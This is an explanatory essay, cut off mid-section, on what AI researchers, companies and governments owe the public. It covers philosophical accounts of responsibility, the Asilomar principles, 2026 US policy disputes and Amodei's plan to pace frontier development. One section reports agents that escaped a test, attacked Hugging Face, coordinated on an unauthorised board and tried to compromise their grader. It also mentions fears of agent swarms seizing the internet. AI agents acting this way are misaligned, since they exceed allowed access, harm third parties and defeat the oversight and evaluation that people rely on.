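# Responsibilities of leaders in developing transformative AI: researchers, firms and governments

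## Who leads AI development, and what it means to be responsible for it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A fairly small number of researchers, company executives and public officials make the decisions that could bring it about, and people disagree sharply about what they owe everyone else. In this dispute, "leader" means anyone whose position lets them change the course of AI, regardless of their management skill.

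### What makes AI transformative

The term comes from a grant-maker's planning. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and wanted a name for the kind of AI that would justify the attention. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, supplied the comparison with the two revolutions. He admitted that it leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed test, which a technology passes by meeting any one of three conditions:

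- AI could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that later gets most of the credit for a transition on that scale.
- AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

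None of these requires a machine with a human-like mind. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and "superintelligence" means one that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. Both terms compare AI with humans, whereas Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, so a system with large gaps in its abilities could still count if it were strong enough in a few areas that matter. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but said nobody could forecast it with confidence. Two of the technical advisers he named, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that now build the most capable systems.

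Other people use "transformative" for much smaller changes, and Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* is a short note meant to prevent confusion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce the confusion by sorting the changes into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Narrowly transformative AI would change one part of life in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Their plain "transformative AI" would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative AI" would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which Karnofsky calls simply transformative. Someone who says that AI is already transformative may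 therefore mean only that its effects are comparable to those of electricity.

Irreversibility matters a good deal for responsibility, because finding out who was at fault for a change may not help repair it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also found no consensus that any single technology produced the earlier revolutions alone. Clusters of inventions and other social factors seem to have produced them together. If AI follows the same pattern, there may be no single inventor or company to hold responsible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it possible that radical change could arrive without milder kinds coming first, so no one can count on a warning.

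### Who can decide what

Researchers decide what to work on, what to publish and what to refuse. One researcher's refusal rarely stops a project, but many refusing together can have influence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the Google employees who objected in 2018 to the company's part in Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Researchers also make rules for one another. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to address the broader impacts of their submissions.

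Company heads and boards decide what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026 there are only a few, including Anthropic under Amodei, OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, and Meta. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the strongest Chinese developers. Power in these firms is so concentrated that a chief executive with the board's backing can withhold a finished model or release it to hundreds of millions of people.

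Governments can require tests and reports, fund research and computing power, and ban certain uses of AI or exports of chips. The United States has the most influence because most of the leading developers are American. Congress and the states pass laws, and the president issues executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. China and the European Union make rules for their own large markets.

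All of these powers have limits. A researcher who quits leaves the project to others, a board has no say over a rival's model, and a government has limited control over what happens abroad. So asking what one leader could do alone is rarely enough.

### Duty beforehand, blame afterwards

A ship's captain, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Responsibility*, can be responsible in two senses. While the ship is at sea, the captain is responsible for its safety. This is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to bring about or prevent something in future. If the ship is wrecked, people ask whether the captain was responsible for the wreck, meaning whether the captain is to blame. The two senses are connected, since we tend to blame captains who neglected their duty, but captains have that duty even if their ships are never wrecked.

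The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Collective Responsibility* defines forward-looking responsibility as a duty to make sure that a certain state of affairs comes about and to choose sensible means of achieving it. This leaves room for judgment and requires more than complying with a law, order or binding rule. We can give someone a forward-looking responsibility if they can do something about a problem and it is reasonable to expect them to, even if they did not cause it. Whether it is reasonable depends partly on how much they would have to give up, what else they have to do and whether the burden is fair.

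### When many people contribute

Control over a frontier model is divided among many people. Several teams prepare the data, train the system and test it, an executive approves the release, and other firms build products on it. There may also be an official who could have objected. If the model does serious harm, each of them can blame the others.

When many officials contribute to a government decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual responses are to blame the person at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge people individually, asking whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted knowingly and without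 compulsion.

That approach allows fewer excuses than it might seem to. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the excuse that comes most easily to people in a large organisation, which is that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. This is often true, but if it excused one person, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else been ready to do the same thing. To be responsible, executives need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant, but choosing between unpleasant options is still a choice, as when Aristotle's sea captain must throw the cargo overboard or lose the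 ship.

Thompson's cases are oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks, but AI companies have their own version of the first excuse, which is that if they stop, someone less careful will build the technology first. By his argument, a company can't use this excuse to disown what it builds, but that doesn't establish that stopping would make the world safer. Deciding whether a careful company does more good by continuing requires separate evidence about the consequences.

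Thompson concedes that even when every individual has taken a share of the blame, the total may be much less than the disaster warrants. He proposes naming particular people in advance to watch how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when its structure makes failure likely. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it. Thompson also wants investigators to examine individual mistakes. He criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, whose 567-page report declined to blame any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons for the decision but thinks it made the report a poorer guide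 for later officials.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young found a similar problem in the clothing trade but proposed a different solution. The American retailer J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, with importers, exporters and contractors between its shops and the workers who sewed the clothes. Factory owners said that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and shoppers had never met the workers. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) still assigned ordinary blame to managers who break labour law or have workers beaten, but she thought blame was inadequate where harm comes from many people following accepted rules. In those cases, she argued, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a forward-looking duty to change it, whether or not they are at fault, and can fulfil that duty only by acting with others.

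Her practical argument is that people who are blamed get defensive and look for someone else to accuse. In AI development they will always find someone, because other people really are involved. Appealing to shared duty gives them less to defend against.

People who share a responsibility need not bear it equally. In the 2005 essay, Young treats the power to influence the process as an important measure of each person's responsibility. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, she added privilege, interest and collective ability. Privilege matters because people in favoured positions often have some capacity to change things. Interest extends responsibility to people who suffer from the arrangement, since they have their own reasons to act. People have collective ability when they can mobilise others through groups they already belong to. By these measures, the head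 of a frontier developer has a great deal of responsibility. A researcher there has less power alone, but is also responsible because they have colleagues and professional bodies to act with.

Young's account fits AI imperfectly. She was writing about an injustice already under way, with thousands or millions of contributors, whereas much of the harm that people fear from AI lies ahead, and a few hundred people may hold most of the power over it. A chief executive who wants to delay a model can do so without organising a movement. Young's insistence on acting together makes more sense for competition among developers, which no single developer can end. Her account also ties the duty to taking part, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that those who caused a problem may not be the ones who can now fix it. For example, a government that never funded a model may still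 be the only body able to restrain the companies that train such models.

### What the field agreed to in 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California to find out whether the field agreed on any of these questions. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers distilled a list of principles from existing reports, surveyed the attendees, revised the list, had small groups critique it and then surveyed everyone again. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

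The ninth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls designers and builders of AI systems "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with both a responsibility and an opportunity to shape those implications. This language is forward-looking, and because it includes "misuse", builders can't disclaim responsibility for a system just because a customer abused it. The fifth principle is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another calls for strict controls on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next.

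But "designers and builders" covers both junior engineers and chief executives, without specifying who has more responsibility. Several other principles don't assign responsibility to anyone, including those stating that risks must be "subject to planning and mitigation efforts" and that an arms race in autonomous weapons "should be avoided". One principle calls for a healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers, but none specifies what a government must do. The principles also provide no body to judge compliance, no penalties, and no advice for a careful team whose rival won't cooperate. These gaps probably help explain the 90% support. Some signatories still had doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disliked what he saw as a suggestion in one principle that superhuman AI might be close, and was more worried about job loss and terrorists using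 AI.

Blue and Hogan (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Getting democracy wrong*, drawing on the history of biotechnology to argue that the principles show the limits of letting scientists and industry regulate themselves. A 2023 California resolution, ACR 96, sets out the principles (LegiScan), but a resolution of this kind puts no legal duty on developers, so it did not settle the hard questions the conference had left open.

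People who disagree about someone's duty will also disagree about when to blame them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of voluntary euthanasia, which some call mercy and others murder. Similarly, a company that releases a powerful model on schedule has either done its job or failed at it, depending on what the job was. There are four competing views of that job. The first is that leaders should win the contest to build advanced AI while obeying the same kinds of law as any other business. The second is that careful companies should be at the front, where they can set the pace and raise safety standards for the rest. The third is that nobody should build the most powerful systems. The fourth is that elected governments should set the limits, and that companies should have no authority to set them for everyone else.

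## The view that leading means winning within ordinary law

On the first view, leaders have a fairly modest job. A company should build useful products within the law, and a government should keep its country ahead and remove obstacles. Supporters of this view disagree about how dangerous AI is. President Donald Trump calls the worst fears a hoax, while the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks AI could give real help to people planning biological or cyber attacks. But they all believe that hasty rules would do damage of their own and that companies shouldn't make policy for everyone else.

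### Spending other people's money

The argument against companies making policy is much older than the technology. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) starts from the fact that a corporate executive is an employee of the shareholders, who generally want as much money as possible. If an executive's "social responsibility" means anything, it must sometimes mean acting against the shareholders' interest, for example by cutting pollution further than the law requires or the business needs. Shareholders then pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or workers through lower wages. In effect, executives who do this are taxing people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected them to do either.

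Friedman also doubted that executives would pursue social goals well. Skill at running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation, and customers can leave for a less scrupulous competitor. Some people reply that certain problems are too urgent to wait for politics. Friedman answered that these people have failed to persuade a majority and want to get undemocratically what they couldn't get democratically. An AI executive who withholds a valuable model because of a private estimate of the risk to humanity is open to the same charge.

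Friedman's doctrine leaves room for caution. He wanted executives to respect "ethical custom" as well as law and to compete without deception, so a company that lied about a known danger would be breaking his rules. He allowed that owners may want something other than profit, so investors who knowingly buy into a cautious company have no grounds to object to its caution. He also accepted precautions that pay for themselves. Business leaders have since moved away from his view, at least in public. Meaghe (2020), writing in the Financial Times, noted that the Business Roundtable, a group of American executives, had rejected the primacy of shareholder value the year before, though she thought companies had not yet changed their conduct to match.

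### "Go ahead"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capability, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He then posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. In another post, reported in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Friedman made a similar complaint in 1970, when he saw a "suicidal impulse" in businessmen who called for price controls.

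David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a more developed answer. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can set the pace without anyone's permission. In his view, they don't need a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that overrides product liability, or outside evaluators to police rivals who aren't at the frontier. He said that making those things a condition of slowing down would "look like blackmail". He later told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

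This is a fair challenge to executives who say they are frightened of their own products, but it differs from Friedman's view. He wanted political institutions to pursue social aims and executives to stay out of it, whereas Sacks tells executives to act by themselves and stop asking for legislation. Sacks reconciles the two positions by claiming that caution is good business. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After that, he argued, customers want reliability more than raw power, and a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to enormous legal claims. If he is right, executives can be cautious without sacrificing shareholders' money. But if the dangerous model is also the profitable one, an executive who follows Friedman will generally build it until the law forbids it.

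Antitrust law also complicates Sacks's advice. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the companies "to agree not to build it", but agreements between competitors to hold back a product are generally suspect under that law. Without some legal assurance, each company would have to slow down separately and hope that the other did too.

Vice President JD Vance was more worried about AI companies' motives. He felt "a little bit weird" about them begging the government to regulate them and thought it might be "a bit of a Trojan horse", though IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he didn't explain what they might hope to gain. He still wanted the White House and Congress to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

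### How regulation could protect the companies that ask for it

What the companies might gain is protection from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and in AI the argument goes like this:

1. A safety law requires risk assessments, audits and perhaps outside evaluators inside the company.
2. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.
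3. A large developer can spread that cost over its revenue. A start-up can't, so it sells itself, stays out of the regulated business or never opens.
4. With fewer entrants, the established companies face less competition.
5. They therefore have a reason to ask for the law and to help write it, whatever they believe about safety.

Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $40 million. Sacks made this argument again when Amodei proposed legislation in November. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

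The third step is the weak point because it depends on whom the law covers. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would scale its audits and assessments to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A start-up might then pay little. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their guardrails. A law would have to cover those models to address that danger, which would bring back the fixed costs.

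Trump's complaint and Sacks's are also hard to reconcile. If the proposed rules would bankrupt the leading companies, those companies can't be asking for them in order to get richer.

The evidence on motive is mixed. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the calls for a slowdown might be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the frontier labs. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed in September that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. By the end of November, according to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, a real but modest sacrifice. Politicians have motives too, and Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats Vance's half-sceptical position as an act aimed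 at the next presidential election. Because a rule could raise Anthropic's profits and still prevent an accident, proof of a selfish motive would be a good reason for Congress to read the bill closely, but not enough to decide how to vote on it.

### Experiments, lawsuits and disclosure

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has a more positive account of what government should do. Frazier (2025) argues in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* that developers learn how to fix AI's flaws by deploying it and tolerating errors that are "small and diverse". He wants Congress to create regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under relaxed rules, and safe harbours that shield them from some legal claims. Under his proposal, states could no longer enforce laws that treat the slightest chance of existential disaster as grounds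 for extreme precaution.

Frazier also thinks government has a duty to spread the technology. He proposes an Office of AI Adoption modelled on the Rural Electrification Administration, because the places that got electricity late fell behind in economic opportunity and life expectancy. The best argument for the whole view may be that delay also harms people, even if they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

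Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records. In late 2025, before that announcement, he published a draft federal law in *Be It Enacted*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The draft relies on the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, to compensate people whom AI harms. A statute called Section 230 shields internet services from many common-law claims, but Ball argues that AI developers have no comparable protection and that a new liability law is therefore unnecessary.

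He also proposes two disclosure duties. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", which describes how they intend a model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children. The duties have separate thresholds because a company can spend heavily on research without selling a product. Safe Superintelligence, for example, plans to release nothing until it reaches superintelligence, so it would have to disclose how it handles severe risks but wouldn't have to publish a specification.

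In return, states could not pass AI-specific laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. General laws, such as consumer protection and civil rights law, would still apply to AI. Ball accepts that the risks justify some action but expects detailed government instructions to cause more problems than they solve. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that his big concern is locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so creating the world that regulators wanted to avoid.

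### When the damage is too large to pay for

Liability can prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $1 billion. If liability were its only concern, the developer would lose money by spending $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though everyone else would benefit greatly. These sums are plausible, since Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Compensation would be meaningless after a disaster that killed a large part of the population.

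Courts are also slow. They can extract large sums, such as the $17 billion that Meta agreed to pay state attorneys general. But at a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman said that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) had been filling the gap left by three decades without a regulatory framework for social media. Frazier, on the same panel, worried that only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold AI labs accountable, a problem that plaintiffs will also face.

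Sacks replies that the market punishes unreliable models before any court does, which may be true of faults that customers notice. He also says that a company unable to control a system shouldn't build it. That is good advice, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company that is wrongly confident. Frazier replies that remote possibilities can't justify blocking useful products. That is reasonable for small, varied errors, but a flaw in one model used by millions of people could produce the same error everywhere at once. His safe harbours would also weaken the liability that Sacks depends on. Ball's disclosure duties come closest to filling the gap because they apply before any harm occurs, but a developer could honestly describe an inadequate plan and still carry on.

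Trump replies that the government already has the power it needs. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. So officials can act before a disaster under existing law. But companies can't easily plan around decisions of that kind, which should trouble people who hold this view, since it promises ordinary, predictable law.

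Critics mostly want to add regulation to liability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulating them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but not enough on its own. The European Union is trying both. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, alongside its AI Act, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, claimants must show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless.

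### What a lead over China buys

Those who point to competition with China argue that an American slowdown would give up the lead without making anyone safer. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks told CBS. House Speaker Mike Johnson said much the same about rushing to regulate in an emergency session of Congress. If they are right, the same dangerous systems would arrive a little later, built by developers whom American voters and courts cannot control.

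ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how far ahead the United States would remain. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind. But Chinese developers gain a lot from following American ones, by training on their models' outputs (known as distillation), copying proven methods and buying training materials after the price has dropped. The analysis estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without that help. It draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power.

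The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on its form. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on limited evidence about distillation. They also cover only moderate measures, so they don't refute Sacks's claim about pausing everything. American companies are now making distillation harder. If they succeed, the United States will have a bigger lead and more room to slow down, but holding models back will do less to slow China.

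A comfortable lead helps safety somewhat, because it gives a country time to stop and test, but only if the country is willing to use that time. Vance wants to "do things smartly" while staying "ahead of the curve", and Johnson wants companies to take charge of making AI safer, but neither said how much of the lead he would give up for safety. A lead also doesn't prevent accidents at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the two companies that Sacks says are setting the pace.

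## The view that careful companies should lead and set the pace

Dario Amodei agrees with much of the case for staying ahead. He expects somebody to build very powerful AI, and he doesn't want an authoritarian government to do it first. He also co-founded Anthropic on the idea that a careful company at the front can change how its competitors behave, which he calls a "race to the top". His September and November 2026 calls for a slowdown grew out of the same idea.

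### How good practice is supposed to spread

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on choices developers make. Criminals can do more with a model if its safeguards are weak. People are more likely to lose control of a model if its developer trained it carelessly, can't see what is going on inside it, or won't hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that chooses well makes its own models safer, and Amodei describes how it could make other companies' models safer too, through a race to the top.

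Publishing is the simplest route. If a company finds a better way to control a model's behaviour and publishes it, rivals can use it. Detailed public reports on risk help less directly, by giving outsiders more information when they judge a company or write rules for it.

Hiring also puts pressure on rivals. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and Amodei says many of them came because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

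This is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it is one executive's recollection, with no count of how often it worked. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may cite X because they think it will get them hired, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Hiring probably also spreads some practices better than others. A company that keeps losing engineers can publish a safety policy fairly easily, but it is much less likely to give up three months of its lead to win them back.

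Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but he admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works when a company is further back, but less powerfully.

### Total risk with the company and without it

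Amodei's central claim is that a company run this way can make the total risk from AI, counting every developer, lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He doesn't claim that Anthropic's models are harmless. A company with a perfect safety record for its own models could still fail to lower the total risk if it made other developers hurry.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that without the company, AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company's methods spread, and if nothing else changed they would cut the chance to 8%. But the company also makes the race faster, which leaves less time for safety research and for passing laws. Suppose that each month lost in this way adds a quarter of a percentage point:

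total risk with the company = 8% + (0.25% × months of acceleration)

If the company speeds up the field by four months, the total is 9%, and the world is still better off with the company. At eight months the total is back to 10%, which cancels the benefit. At twelve months it is 11%, and the world would have been safer without the company. If each lost month added half a point instead, four months would cancel the benefit.

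Nobody knows the real numbers, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but the example helps show where people disagree. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of the "top" is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On that view, good practice would lower the 10% only slightly, perhaps to 9.5%, and two months of acceleration would cancel the gain. He also notes Amodei's admission that the strategy works from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

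Another difficulty is that any company can reason this way. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each frontier lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, so if several companies join the race for this reason, all of them speed up AI development but only some bring the extra care.

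### Why slowing down made little sense in 2023

The straight line in the example is too simple, because a month may matter more at some times than at others. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because there was no good answer to what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares trying to align them (make them act as people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from watching them go wrong. He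 believes an extra year or two of that research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

If he is right, a month of acceleration did little harm in Anthropic's early years but does a lot now. But time is useful for making policy as well as for research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello, and wrote that Congress can take several years to act. Slower AI development from 2023 onwards would have given Congress some of that time.

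Amodei answers that lawmakers would probably have used them badly. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests like those for aircraft, but he still warned against going further than the evidence supported. Three months later he wanted all frontier AI development to slow down, and he gave two reasons.

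### AI that builds AI, and the agents that escaped

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Using AI this way is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, since people still direct the work. In the full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei says current models can't do this but might soon be able to. The danger is that each model would speed up work on the next one while the people checking them worked no faster.

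His second reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the escape and break-in of July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* puts the number of escaped agents at about 1,200. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, which had nothing to do with their task. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other development.

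Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timeline is his own judgment, and the incident can't confirm it. The incident does show that a leading developer lost control of a large number of agents during a test, when it was supposed to be watching them closely.

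Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported autonomous cyberattacks by their agents. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, and he says every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic's incidents support the case for slowing down, but they also weaken the case for a race to the top, because they give reason to doubt that even careful companies can develop frontier AI safely at the present speed.

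### The September plan

Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's plan has three steps. Each involves more people than the last and is harder as a result, though he doesn't insist on taking them in order.

Amodei would start with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and records. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk teams. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The rest of the plan depends on these evaluators, because a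 company that slows down needs a way to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. A company can let evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic committed to doing so at once.

The next step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describe a possible rule under which a developer whose model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate would have to meet specified alignment standards before developing or releasing it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wants governments to help, but because laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards immediately.

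The last step is global coordination, which mainly means reaching agreements with China. Amodei would begin with something narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and then seek agreement on testing before release. A shared limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would come later. He also mentions a full pause but thinks it unlikely because it would be hard to verify. In the meantime, he wants to widen the American lead by restricting chip exports and stopping unauthorised distillation.

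The plan is weakest in how it deals with China. Amodei's precedent for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. But satellites could count missiles, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only if China let them in.

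The same article draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race, produced by the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Amodei's fear matches one of the model's four outcomes, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting once it believes that a catastrophe would harm it more. Cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. This suggests that sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing could do more than Amodei's plan allows for, although chip controls might still gain time even if they never changed its view of the risk. Amodei also argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits, but he thinks agents might be able to take over the internet within one year.

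The other leaders who backed the call did not adopt all of the plan. Altman promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier developer, wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis said that the details needed working through but that the "direction is correct", according to *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). Amodei needs their agreement more than he did for his earlier strategy, a race to the top, which spreads practices that help a company compete for staff and customers. Slowing down mostly helps the company's competitors, so setting an example is unlikely to be enough.

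### What rivals can lawfully agree to

Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning they won't consider any justification. A pact to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like a restriction of output.

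Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not escape the law by arguing that their industry was an exception.

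Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on the design of a pause. His starting point is a scheme that Alaga and Schuett set out in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The companies could organise this in several ways:

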